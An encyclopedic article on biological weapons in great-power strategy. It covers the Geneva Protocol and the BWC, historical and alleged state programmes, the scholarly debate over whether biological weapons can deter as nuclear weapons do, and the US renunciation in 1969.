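# Biological weapons and nuclear deterrence in great-power strategy

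## What biological weapons are, who has had them and what deterrence means

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin, with its means of delivery, intended to harm people, animals or plants. Governments have run programmes to make such weapons since the early twentieth century. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union held them alongside its nuclear arsenal, as did the United States until 1969. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China now openly keep nuclear weapons, publish policies for their use and rely on them for much of their security, but all five have joined a treaty that bans biological weapons. According to the reference article *Biological Weapons Convention*, no state today declares that it has or wants biological weapons, or defends their use in war as legitimate.

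### Kinds of biological weapon

In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, two historians of state weapons programmes, divide a biological weapon into a payload, which can be bacteria, viruses, fungi or toxins, and a system for spreading it. A toxin is a poison that a living organism makes. Because it is not alive, it cannot multiply in a victim or pass to anyone else, and in that respect it resembles a chemical weapon. The delivery system matters to the definition because hospitals and vaccine makers keep many of the same organisms for ordinary reasons. Biology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military uses, and often only the owner's purpose separates a weapon from a medical sample.

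For strategy, the most important difference between agents is whether the disease spreads from person to person. Anthrax, for practical purposes, does not, so an anthrax attack harms only the people whom the attacker exposes. An attacker who released a contagious disease such as smallpox would lose control of it, and it could reach neutral countries, allies and the attacker's own population. Cross and Carus think that COVID-19 has probably made governments even less willing to release a contagious pathogen on a large scale, but they infer this from how the pandemic went and cite no leader who drew that conclusion.

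Planners have also distinguished lethal agents from incapacitating ones, which are meant to disable people temporarily, not kill them. Incapacitating agents had appeal during the Cold War because sick soldiers tie up an army's doctors and transport, and because an attack that killed few people might bring a milder response. But the label "incapacitating" is based on the attacker's intent and the usual effect on healthy young adults. A disease that most soldiers survive can kill infants, old people and anyone already ill, so an "incapacitating" attack on a city could still kill many people.

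### What deterrence means

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by shaping what it expects to happen if it does. Suppose an attacker hopes for a gain G with probability p and fears a loss L from retaliation with probability q. The attack looks worthwhile only if pG is greater than qL. Leaders do not literally make this calculation, but each method of deterrence works by lowering pG or raising qL.

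Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt an attacker in return, so that it expects to lose more by attacking. US officials call this cost imposition. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced that it would respond to communist aggression by retaliating at places of its own choosing, including with nuclear weapons. It was threatening to do Moscow far more harm than any territory was worth, rather than promising to halt a Soviet army at the border.

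Deterrence by denial works by convincing an attacker that it would gain too little from attacking. For example, in the mid-1970s the US Army briefly operated interceptor missiles in North Dakota to protect the silos of American long-range missiles, so that Soviet planners could not count on destroying those missiles on the ground. Vaccines and good public health serve the same purpose against biological weapons by making a population hard to infect.

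A threat of punishment does little to deter an attacker who can destroy the means of carrying it out. Nuclear strategists therefore care about second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969 so that it can retaliate even if an enemy destroys every base in the country.

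Escalation is a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict, especially across a limit both sides had observed. NATO's strategy of flexible response, adopted in 1967, allowed for escalation. If its conventional forces were losing a war in Europe, the alliance might fire a small number of nuclear weapons to warn Moscow that far worse could follow.

In this scheme, a state might threaten to use biological weapons to deter someone else, or it might need to deter another state from using them. In the second case, the probability q becomes a serious problem, because a victim who cannot establish who caused an outbreak cannot punish anyone for it.

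### What the treaties forbid

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use in war of poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods of warfare", but it does not stop governments from studying, producing and storing germ weapons. Many governments joined on the condition that they could reply in kind to an attack, or that the ban bound them only toward other members. In practice, the Protocol amounted to a pledge not to use these weapons first. Japan and the United States, two of the states that mattered most, did not ratify it until 1970 and 1975 respectively.

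The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the weapons themselves. Under Article I, members undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, make, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins unless a "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" purpose justifies both the type and the quantity. The ban also covers equipment for delivering them in armed conflict. Article II requires members to destroy any they already have or turn them to peaceful purposes, and Article III forbids members to pass weapons to others or help anyone make them. The preamble calls the use of such weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Article I does not list use among the acts it forbids, but members agreed at a 1996 review conference that the ban covers it.

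Article I uses purpose and quantity, rather than a list of organisms, to determine what is banned, so it automatically applies to pathogens that nobody had heard of in 1972. However, this means two governments can disagree about whether the same laboratory is legal, and the BWC has no inspectorate to settle the matter. Members do have an annual exchange of information about their laboratories and past programmes, known as confidence-building measures. In its yearly report on arms control compliance, the US State Department (2025) counted more than 110 submissions for 2024, when the treaty had 186 members. Membership had reached 189 by November 2026, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

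Nuclear law has a different structure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two classes. Any state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Five qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members renounce nuclear weapons. The five may not give theirs away, and Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and does not require them to give up their arsenals in the meantime. Lawyers dispute whether this gives the five a right to possess nuclear weapons or only tolerates their possession. Progress under Article VI has been poor, and the most recent review conference failed at its final stage, as the Arms Control Association reported in *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*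 (2026).

The BWC has no such privileged class, and the same ban binds Russia and Fiji. As a result, a BWC member that announced a stock of biological weapons would be admitting a breach, whereas Britain can announce how many nuclear warheads it means to keep.

### How many states have had programmes

Cross and Carus find that only about two dozen countries have run biological weapons programmes since 1900. Seven had programmes between the world wars. The number active at one time peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after the Biological Weapons Convention had entered into force.

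Most biological weapons programmes in the historical record had fewer than 100 staff, were short-lived and never produced an effective weapon. Cross and Carus judge that only the United States and the Soviet Union could spread agents on a large scale, and they treat the Soviet effort, with its tens of thousands of employees, as an anomaly. After 1945, most programmes belonged to intelligence and security services interested in assassination. Rhodesia and South Africa secretly used biological agents against guerrillas on a small scale.

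Why governments started these programmes is often unclear. The Allies in the Second World War wanted to be able to retaliate if Germany used germ weapons, though the German effort was less advanced than they had supposed. In other cases, scientists pushed for the programmes. Cross and Carus name George Merck in the United States and Paul Fildes in Britain among the advisers who saw that biological agents could in theory become weapons. They add that such advocates rarely had more than a vague idea of how an army would use them. In some cases, the search for a military purpose began only after the programme already existed.

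The figure of two dozen is best read as a count of the programmes that came to light. It rests on the two historians' own research, part of it unpublished, and governments hide biological weapons programmes unusually well. Only the United States and Egypt ever acknowledged a biological capability while they still had a programme. Researchers know a good deal about Taiwan's secret nuclear weapons work, but almost nothing about the biological programme it may have had in the same decades.

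Japan is the only country to have used biological weapons on a large scale, in China during the Second World War. Ishii Shirō, an army doctor, persuaded his superiors to back the work, and his Unit 731, near Harbin in occupied Manchuria, killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. In the early 1940s, Japanese forces caused outbreaks of plague and other diseases among Chinese civilians. Estimates of the dead range from thousands to hundreds of thousands, because the epidemics continued after the attacks and wartime China kept few reliable records. By several accounts, large numbers of Japanese soldiers also fell ill when they advanced into infected districts in 1942. China had no biological weapons, so in the only large-scale case on record, the attacker had no reason to fear retaliation in kind.

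### Whom the United States accuses today

The State Department's April 2025 report, which covers 2024, names four countries. Its findings are one government's assessments, and some are much firmer than others.

The most serious accusation is against Russia, which the State Department judges to have an offensive programme that violates Articles I and II of the Biological Weapons Convention. The department says Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can now produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military objectives. The published evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. It consists largely of renovation work at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad where Soviet scientists weaponised viruses, and Russia's failure to declare its military sites in the annual information exchange.

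Moscow rejects the accusation. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the BWC, and Russia has since said it is committed to the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* (2024). Russian officials now spend more effort on accusing others. In June 2026 General Aleksei Rtishchev, who commands the Russian troops who protect against such weapons, said that documents released by the US director of national intelligence proved Ukraine had broken the BWC, as Feshchuk (2026) reported for the state outlet Vesti. In October a Russian diplomat told a United Nations committee that Moscow was waiting for American answers about military biological activity in Ukraine, the state broadcaster RT reported in *МИД* (2026). Cross and Carus call this campaign disinformation and note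 that people outside Russia and its allies have mostly dismissed it.

The State Department assesses that North Korea has a dedicated national biological weapons programme, with capabilities going back to at least the 1960s, and is violating Articles I and II of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). North Korea joined the BWC in 1987 and has filed only one confidence-building return, in 1990, with nothing to report. Its state news agency denied in December 2017 that the country had any biological weapons.

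American officials make weaker claims about Iran. They believe that it has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes and could use civilian laboratories to produce them at short notice, but they say they do not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to preserve that option. Iran has publicly renounced biological weapons.

The State Department reports concerns about China, citing research on marine toxins at military medical institutions, but does not allege a current biological weapons programme. It also assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with production at two sites, and has never shown that it destroyed what the programme produced. China says that it complies with the BWC and never had an active programme.

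Outsiders cannot easily judge how reliable these findings are, because the State Department keeps part of its evidence classified. Its definition of a programme is also broad, and can include leadership-approved research that has not produced a finished weapon. The American view of Russia has also hardened. The 2010 report found no evidence that Russia's dual-use research broke the treaty, and the 2017 report criticised poor documentation. By 2021 the State Department was asserting that Russia had an offensive programme, in words that a bill in the U.S. Congress later quoted. Outsiders cannot tell whether Russian conduct changed in those years or the intelligence improved.

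American assessments have both overestimated and underestimated other countries' biological weapons programmes. The United States went to war in 2003 partly because it believed Iraq had biological weapons, but investigators concluded in 2005 that Iraq had given up its programme by 1996. Also in 2005, the State Department accused Cuba of at least a limited offensive research effort, but by 2024 its report no longer included the charge. In the last years of the Cold War, American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme, which was then the largest in the world.

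## Whether biological weapons can deter as nuclear weapons do

People have called biological weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb" since the late 1940s. The phrase usually means that a government unable to build nuclear weapons can make biological ones more cheaply, and that these will protect it in the same way, by threatening terrible punishment. Strategy scholars have argued mainly over the second idea, and much of their disagreement is about how certain a punishment has to be to deter.

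### The history of the phrase

In November 1945 George Merck told the US Secretary of War that many countries, large and small, could develop agents for biological warfare without the vast spending that the atomic bomb had required. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) traces the phrase "poor man's atomic bomb" to popular writing of the next few years. It caught on among officials and academics in the 1960s, when Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen and governments were negotiating the NPT. By the 1980s American officials were using it regularly, mostly about poor countries and often without distinguishing chemical from biological weapons. Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, said in 1990 that ten foreign countries had or might have biological warfare programmes. In the Washington Institute's *The Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (1991), Seth Carus applied the phrase, with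 a question mark, to the Middle East.

The leaders of poor countries hardly ever made this argument. Researchers at a Swedish peace institute remarked in the 1970s that, as far as they knew, no "poor man" had ever made it. Poor Toulabi found one later exception. In 1988 Hashemi Rafsanjani, then speaker of the Iranian parliament, called chemical and biological weapons poor man's atomic bombs and said that Iran should at least consider them for its defence. By then Iraq had been attacking Iran with chemical weapons for years, and Poor Toulabi thinks Rafsanjani wanted to be able to reply in kind, a more modest aim than replacing nuclear weapons.

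### Martin's case for biological deterrence

In 2002 the political scientist Susan Martin made a serious academic case that biological weapons can deter as nuclear weapons do. She sees little value in them on the battlefield. She thinks governments want them because the threat of enormous loss of life could deter an enemy from attacking their vital interests.

Martin accepts that the effects of a biological attack are harder to predict than those of a nuclear one, but argues that the possible loss is large enough to make up for this. Suppose a government is considering invading a neighbour and believes there is a one in ten chance that the neighbour would kill several hundred thousand of the invader's people in retaliation. Few conquests are worth that risk. In the terms introduced earlier, q is small, but L is so large that qL still exceeds pG.

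Martin concludes from this that even small states could use biological weapons to keep major powers from intervening against them, as summarised in *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004). The nuclear revolution was the change in great-power relations that came about once each side could destroy the other no matter who struck first. Martin predicts a "biological revolution" that would reach further, because more states can make biological weapons than nuclear ones. She also expects the spread of biological weapons to make international politics more stable.

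Her claim covers only vital interests, and nuclear deterrence is limited in the same way. A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe might deter an invasion but not a border raid, because the raider would doubt that anyone would answer a raid with mass killing.

### Koblentz on uncertain effects and available defences

Gregory Koblentz, also a political scientist, agrees that a biological attack could kill as many people as a nuclear one under the right conditions, but he denies that the two weapons therefore have the same political effect. He describes nuclear deterrence as depending on reliability, the lack of any effective defence, and delivery systems that survive a first strike, as well as on destructive power. A state that has all of these has an assured second strike, while biological weapons would give it only a possible one.

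His first objection is that the effects of biological weapons are too uncertain. Governments know from decades of testing what a nuclear explosion of a given size does to people and buildings. They have no such knowledge of biological weapons, and could get it only through human experiments on a massive scale. The uncertainty also hurts a defender more than an aggressor, because an aggressor can wait for circumstances that suit the weapon, while a retaliating state may be unable to choose when or where it strikes.

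For this reason Koblentz disagrees with Martin about war-fighting as well as deterrence. He thinks biological weapons could be quite useful to a state that starts a war and relies on surprise, but much less useful to one that only wants to avoid being attacked. He compares them to the sword canes and hidden knives that a nineteenth-century newspaper condemned as worthless for self-defence.

His second objection is that people can defend themselves against disease. A government can vaccinate before an attack, and because infections take days to develop, doctors have some time to treat victims afterwards. There is no comparable defence against a nuclear explosion. Malet and Rogers, in *Biological Weapons and Security Dilemmas*, likewise think assured destruction is highly unlikely with biological weapons because a target could defend itself. Koblentz adds that a state planning to retaliate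 loses confidence if it knows its opponent could put defences in place, even if none exist yet.

His example is the American smallpox vaccination campaign of December 2002. With war against Iraq approaching, the United States planned to vaccinate nearly a million soldiers, health officials and medical workers. By late 2003 it had vaccinated more than 500,000 military personnel, but fewer than 40,000 civilians against a goal of 440,000. The campaign is good evidence that a rich country can protect its army, but poor evidence that it can protect the cities that Martin's deterrent would threaten.

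Koblentz's case against biological deterrence is in some tension with his claims, elsewhere in the same article, that biological warfare strongly favours the attacker and that defending a large population against many different agents would be daunting. He can hold both views because a defender does much better if it knows what attack to expect. His case therefore depends heavily on what happens when a state tells its enemies what biological weapons it has.

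### Why a secret weapon does not deter

A state that wants to deter an enemy must convince the enemy that it has the weapon and can deliver it. Nuclear powers can do this easily by testing a bomb or parading a missile through the capital, without revealing anything that would help the enemy's population survive.

A government that tried to prove the same thing about a biological arsenal would have to reveal something about which agents it had and how it meant to deliver them. Its opponent could then stock the right drugs, vaccinate the people most at risk and watch hospitals for early cases, so the arsenal would lose much of its value. If the government belonged to the BWC, it would also be admitting a breach. It therefore has strong reasons to say nothing about the arsenal, which would then deter nobody.

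Secrecy is also an unreliable way to protect a deterrent. A missile submarine stays hard to find even though everyone knows it exists, but a single defector can expose a secret biological arsenal. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Soviet biological weapons institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a more senior Soviet official, went to the United States in 1992, and Hussein Kamel, the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995.

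Koblentz thinks secrecy defeated Iraq's attempt at deterrence during the 1991 Gulf War, one of two such cases he gives. Iraq held mobile missiles with chemical and biological warheads in reserve, and their commanders had orders to fire if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. Neither the United States nor Israel knew about this arrangement until Iraqi officials disclosed it in 1995, so it cannot have influenced what either country did in the war.

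Iraq's programme was only partly secret. The Washington Institute study noted just after the war that Saddam Hussein had claimed to have missiles that could carry biological weapons, and American intelligence knew enough for the United States to vaccinate part of its forces. Iraq therefore had the disadvantages of both secrecy and disclosure, because its enemies knew enough to prepare but did not know about the standing orders, which were the part most likely to make them cautious.

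The other case is North Korea in the late 1960s. Its leaders reportedly behaved aggressively because they believed their new chemical and biological weapons would deter a strong American response. Washington did not know about the weapons and reacted forcefully. The North Koreans then moderated their behaviour and reconsidered how useful the weapons were. Koblentz relies on a single study for this account. Both arsenals were partly chemical, so the two cases are better evidence about secrecy than about biological weapons in particular.

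Koblentz allows that biological weapons might play a smaller role, by deterring another state from using biological weapons or by adding something to a state's general ability to deter. Even governments that say they want them for deterrence may have other plans. Iraq told the United Nations in 1995 that it had developed its strategic chemical and biological weapons as a deterrent, but inspectors found evidence that it had also planned to use them in surprise attacks.

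### A worked example

The table uses illustrative numbers, which come from neither author, to show where Martin and Koblentz disagree. Here, the risk that an attacker perceives is the probability it assigns to the weapon existing, times the chance that the weapon works, times the chance that the victim uses it.

| Deterrent | Belief that it exists | Chance that it works | Chance of use | Perceived risk |
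|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 0.45 |
| Biological, mostly secret | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Biological, openly shown | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

If successful retaliation would kill a million people, the nuclear deterrent threatens the attacker with about 450,000 expected deaths and the secret biological one with 60,000, less than a seventh as many. But, as Martin argues, 60,000 deaths is still more than most governments would accept for most of what they might gain by attacking.

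Koblentz disputes the first two inputs. Secrecy keeps the first low, while uncertain effects and available defences reduce the second. Better defences would also reduce the number of deaths if an attack succeeded. The chance of use is the same in every row because the two authors do not disagree about it.

The last row shows why Koblentz thinks secrecy is such a problem. The state has proved that it has the weapon, so the opponent's belief that it does rises from 0.3 to 0.9. But the opponent also uses what it has learned to prepare, and the chance that the weapon works falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Expected deaths drop to 45,000, so the deterrent is weaker, and the state has also broken the treaty in public. With these numbers, the state gains from openness only if the chance that the weapon works stays above about 0.13.

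How far that chance would fall depends on the opponent. A rich country with a large drug industry could make much better use of a disclosure than a poor one. Koblentz says that limiting the damage is most feasible for advanced states facing less sophisticated enemies. This weakens Martin's boldest claim, that small states could hold off great powers, because a small state would lose most by revealing its weapons to such opponents.

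Multiplying probabilities also hides a disagreement about how leaders think. It treats a 6 per cent chance of losing a million people as equal to the certain loss of 60,000. Leaders who dwell on the worst case would find the gamble more frightening than the certain loss, which supports Martin's argument, but others might ignore a threat they can barely confirm, which supports Koblentz's.

Nuclear history partly supports Martin. For many years after its first test in 1964, China had a small nuclear force that a Soviet or American first strike might have largely destroyed, and neither superpower attacked. Perhaps the threat of retaliation can deter even when retaliation is not assured. But both superpowers knew that the Chinese weapons existed and what one would do to a city, and they had other reasons not to start a war with China.

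### Baum's proposal to replace nuclear weapons

In early 2015 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, became interested in biological deterrence for a different reason. He worried about nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight for years. Harvests could fail worldwide, including in countries that took no part in the war. Baum wanted what he called "winter-safe deterrence", threats that were severe enough to prevent a war but did not pose this danger to everybody else.

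In a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum named non-contagious biological weapons as one of two viable replacements for nuclear weapons. Using them would not darken the sky or start a pandemic, and he wrote that they "could work well if deterrence required threatening large human populations".

Koblentz (2015), in *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, replied in the same magazine. He called the moral and legal implications of starting a global biological arms race "disturbing", but set them aside to focus on strategy. He repeated his earlier arguments and now counted the need for secrecy as a separate, third objection. He concluded that biological weapons might do unacceptable damage, but that no state could be assured of inflicting it.

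Baum's idea is harder to dismiss than Martin's on one point, the legal need for secrecy. Baum was writing about replacing nuclear arsenals, and if the nuclear powers did that openly and by agreement, they would first have to change or leave the BWC. They would then have no legal reason to hide their new weapons, but they would still have a strategic one, because a rival that learned what was in an arsenal could prepare for it and so weaken it. Each government's confidence in its own deterrent would depend on what its rivals had recently discovered. A nervous government might then be tempted to strike while its weapons still worked.

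Koblentz did not try to settle whether winter-safe deterrence is worth pursuing. Someone as worried about nuclear winter as Baum might accept a deterrent that failed more often if its failures were less catastrophic for the world. To defend that choice, they would have to estimate how much more often the deterrent would fail and how many people would die each time. The uncertainties Koblentz describes make both very hard to estimate.

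### When a state would reveal its weapons

Koblentz thinks states with biological weapons have little choice but to keep them secret. Biberman (2021), in *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare*, treats secrecy as a choice. Concealing a capability lets a state surprise an enemy with it, while revealing it may deter the enemy from attacking. She borrows from the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long the idea that a government has more reason to conceal a capability if few others have anything like it, and also if an opponent who learned of it could counter it effectively.

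Biberman thinks a government's choice to reveal or conceal a biological capability depends on how badly it needs a deterrent. States without nuclear weapons have nothing else as frightening, so she expects them to reveal the capability. Nuclear states can already deter attacks on their survival, so she expects them to conceal it to keep the advantage of surprise.

Biberman's prediction is about genetically engineered weapons, and she has not tested it. She agrees that older biological weapons could not deter, because their results were always uncertain, but she expects new technology to remove the uncertainty. The older programmes do not fit her prediction very well. The two states that acknowledged a biological capability were Egypt, which had no nuclear weapons and so fits the prediction, and the United States, which had thousands. Iraq and Rhodesia had no nuclear weapons but kept their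 biological work secret.

She also gives little weight to the BWC. A non-nuclear state that announced a biological arsenal would give its enemies a justification for sanctions, and perhaps for attacking before the arsenal was ready. The states that most need a deterrent are often least able to withstand sanctions or an attack.

Biberman suggests a way around Koblentz's problem. She thinks that because the technology is so widely available, a state might deter others by announcing that it was willing to use such weapons and giving some sign that it was serious, without proving that it had them. In the worked example, this would make the opponent more likely to believe the threat without telling it what to vaccinate against. But a state with no weapons could make the same announcement, and its opponents would know that.

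### Whether states treat one weapon as a substitute for the other

If biological weapons were a cheap substitute for nuclear ones, states still trying to get nuclear weapons would be more likely to start a biological programme, and states that already had nuclear weapons would be less likely to. Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang reported evidence of roughly this pattern in 2014, but Poor Toulabi reran their test with new data and did not find it.

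Horowitz and Narang counted 16 countries that sought biological weapons and 11 that possessed them between 1945 and 2000. Poor Toulabi traced the accusations to their original sources and found that many rested on vague government claims, which later authors had repeated until they looked like established facts. Poor Toulabi's list has ten countries seeking biological weapons and six possessing them between 1946 and 2010. A country counts as seeking them only if it decided to start a programme aimed at producing weapons or there is evidence that it was working on one. This standard is evidently stricter than that of Cross and Carus, whose count is higher.

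Poor Toulabi used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country without a programme will start one in a given year. The results are ratios, so 2 means that a circumstance doubles the chance and 0.5 means that it halves it. The test covered more than 180 countries from 1945 to 2000, or about 7,400 country-years in the simpler version. Poor Toulabi kept the original design and changed only the chemical and biological data, leaving the older coding in place for a few countries, such as China, whose history was too unclear to settle.

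Horowitz and Narang found that having nuclear weapons reduced the chance of starting a biological programme almost to zero. Poor Toulabi shows that this is misleading. In Horowitz and Narang's data, five of the nine nuclear states already had biological weapons when they acquired nuclear ones, so they could not have started a biological programme afterwards. With the new data, the ratio for nuclear possession is 0.84 in the simpler version of the test and 1.99 in the version with controls such as wealth, alliances and treaty membership. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from 1.

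The results are less clear for countries that were still seeking nuclear weapons. In the simpler version, they were about 2.6 times as likely to start seeking biological weapons, a statistically significant result. With the controls added, the ratio falls to about 1.6 and is no longer significant. Poor Toulabi's conclusion that neither seeking nor having nuclear weapons has a significant effect therefore holds only in the fuller version. The simpler result could indicate substitution, but it could also mean that some governments want every powerful weapon they can get.

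Other results count against the "poor man" part of the phrase. National wealth made no real difference to whether a country sought biological weapons. A chemical weapons programme was a far better predictor than any nuclear factor. In the simpler version, the ratio for countries seeking chemical weapons was 67. The two states with large-scale biological programmes, the United States and the Soviet Union, also had the largest nuclear arsenals. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, partly because it judged nuclear weapons sufficient for deterrence.

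Still, ten countries are very few for a statistical test, which could easily miss a moderate effect. At least one government did think of biological weapons as a substitute. Iraqi officials said they had wanted a biological deterrent as a stopgap because a nuclear weapon would take so long to develop. The programme employed only about a hundred people in the 1980s, and Poor Toulabi judges that the arsenal it produced had barely any military significance.

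One of the control variables may also be evidence of a kind of substitution. Countries with a nuclear-armed ally were less than half as likely to start seeking biological weapons, with a ratio of 0.41. The ally's nuclear protection may have met a need that biological weapons would otherwise have served. The test cannot distinguish this explanation from two others, that powerful allies discouraged such programmes or that the countries they protected had less interest in them to begin with.

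## Why the United States gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union built more

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme into the largest that any country has had. Both governments already had thousands of nuclear warheads, so their decisions are the best available test of what biological weapons are worth to a nuclear power. The American decision is much easier to study because historians have the minutes of the meeting at which Nixon's advisers argued about it. For the Soviet Union, they rely mostly on defectors, interviews and a few documents.

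### The American review of 1969

Nixon inherited an unsettled policy on biological weapons. According to a 1960 briefing summarised in the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting*, the United States had been prepared since 1956 to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they would make its forces more effective. By 1969 it had renounced first use of lethal biological weapons, but a president could still order first use of incapacitating ones.

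The programme had also become an embarrassment. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army proving ground in Utah after a nerve agent test, and other governments were criticising American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for an immediate review, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the declassified papers. Nixon ordered one in May 1969. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 59* required the departments to assess the threat to the United States and its allies and set out alternatives to existing policy.

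Officials gave President Nixon four options for biological weapons. The United States could keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons, or keep only incapacitating ones. It could give up its weapons but continue offensive and defensive research. The last option was to do only defensive research, with just enough offensive work to avoid being surprised by someone else's discovery. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon on 17 November that every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported this last option.

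The staff of the National Security Council made the clearest military case for giving up biological weapons in a summary written in October. They described biological agents as cheap and highly toxic but hard to control and unreliable, and concluded that lethal ones had "no clearly defined military utility". In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would probably be redundant. In a smaller war, retaliating with them would take too long, because the United States would have to notice the attack, deliver its own weapons, and then wait for the enemy's population to fall ill.

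Keeping a full capability would also have meant expanding the programme. The existing stocks were small, and because biological agents decay, the army had to keep replacing them. The staff judged that expansion would do unacceptable political damage and give the country no military advantage.

They did find one possible use. Incapacitating agents might help the United States if it used them first against an unprepared and unsophisticated enemy that could not escalate, by which they meant "third world" forces. But first use would have violated international law as most governments understood it, and no agency, except possibly the Joint Chiefs, supported an arsenal of incapacitating agents alone.

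### Who argued what

The National Security Council met on 18 November. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014) reprints the minutes and Kissinger's briefing papers. Nixon began by calling the subject "difficult and unpleasant" and saying that those present had little real knowledge of it.

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the weapons. He said their main value was deterrence, and that the programme was cheap at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. It was also the only one in the "free world". The production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start work within 30 days, but would take two or three years to reopen once closed. The Chiefs thought being unable to respond to a biological attack would be a catastrophe, and nobody could verify what the Soviet Union had.

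Wheeler also said that the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons. The biological stockpile, which he measured in pounds rather than tons, therefore had little use. His best remaining argument for keeping it was that a nuclear reply could lead to further nuclear escalation, so a president might want another way to respond.

Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, doubted that biological weapons could serve as an alternative to nuclear retaliation. He estimated that the effects of an attack might not appear for two weeks and that retaliation would take two more. For comparison, the army's chemical stocks in Germany would have lasted only eight to ten days in combat. DuBridge added that scientists did not know how the diseases would spread or whether they would cause epidemics. If the country needed a non-nuclear way to retaliate,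 he preferred chemical weapons.

Laird was blunter, telling the meeting that biological warfare "does not have a deterrent quality". Kissinger remarked that the available incapacitating agent was lethal to anyone without two nurses. By the end, Wheeler had conceded most of the argument, saying that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than chemical ones and would like a minimal defensive research programme.

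The Chiefs would have had to fight with these weapons, and military leaders rarely volunteer to lose an option, particularly a cheap one. That they gave way so easily at this meeting, when they could have insisted on keeping the weapons, suggests they did not think biological weapons were important in a war with the Soviet Union.

### Public and private reasons

In his public remarks a week later, Nixon said that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and damage the health of future generations. He renounced all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate.

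His advisers had said much the same about unpredictability in private, so the argument was not just for the public. The warning about global epidemics applied less to the American arsenal, because most of its agents did not spread from person to person. It was a better reason to keep biological weapons from other countries than to destroy American ones.

Nixon left out the role of nuclear weapons, which he had little reason to mention when announcing a step towards peace on television. In Kissinger's paper for the meeting, the first argument for keeping only a research programme was that the nuclear deterrent already discouraged any strategic attack with lethal biological weapons. William Safire, a White House speechwriter, later recalled Nixon putting it more crudely, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

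Nixon also did not say that giving up biological weapons would help protect chemical ones. The day before the meeting, Laird had told Kissinger that nobody could support biological warfare, although people could support biological research. At the meeting, he complained that people who opposed biological weapons usually opposed chemical ones too, and that the United States was on the verge of losing its chemical capability, which he considered necessary for deterrence. He wanted the government to treat the two separately, and Nixon agreed. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the classified order that followed, required officials to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare". It kept a chemical arsenal for retaliation and allowed the stocks in Germany to stay.

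Giving up biological weapons also had diplomatic benefits. In July 1969 Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons alone, and defensive research was the only one of the four options that would let the United States support it without major changes. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, reported general concern there about chemical and biological warfare. Nixon told the meeting that public relations were very important and asked for a positive statement showing leadership. He also suggested moving some of the research to the health department because this "relaxes the scientists", and the government could still get the information it needed.

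People outside the government also raised the risk of proliferation. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, argued that the United States should not pioneer a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. The United States already had an enormous lead in expensive weapons, and the spread of cheap ones could only reduce it. A United Nations study had just estimated the cost of causing civilian casualties over a square kilometre at $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological weapons. Koblentz, who reports these figures, notes that nobody knows how the study arrived at them.

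It is uncertain how much the fear of teaching other countries by example influenced Nixon. The National Security Council staff noted that virtually any industrial country could produce biological agents, but this fear hardly appears in the minutes of 18 November, when officials talked mainly about military value, Soviet capabilities, treaties and the public. Nixon could give up the weapons because they had little military value, and he probably chose to do so in 1969 for political reasons.

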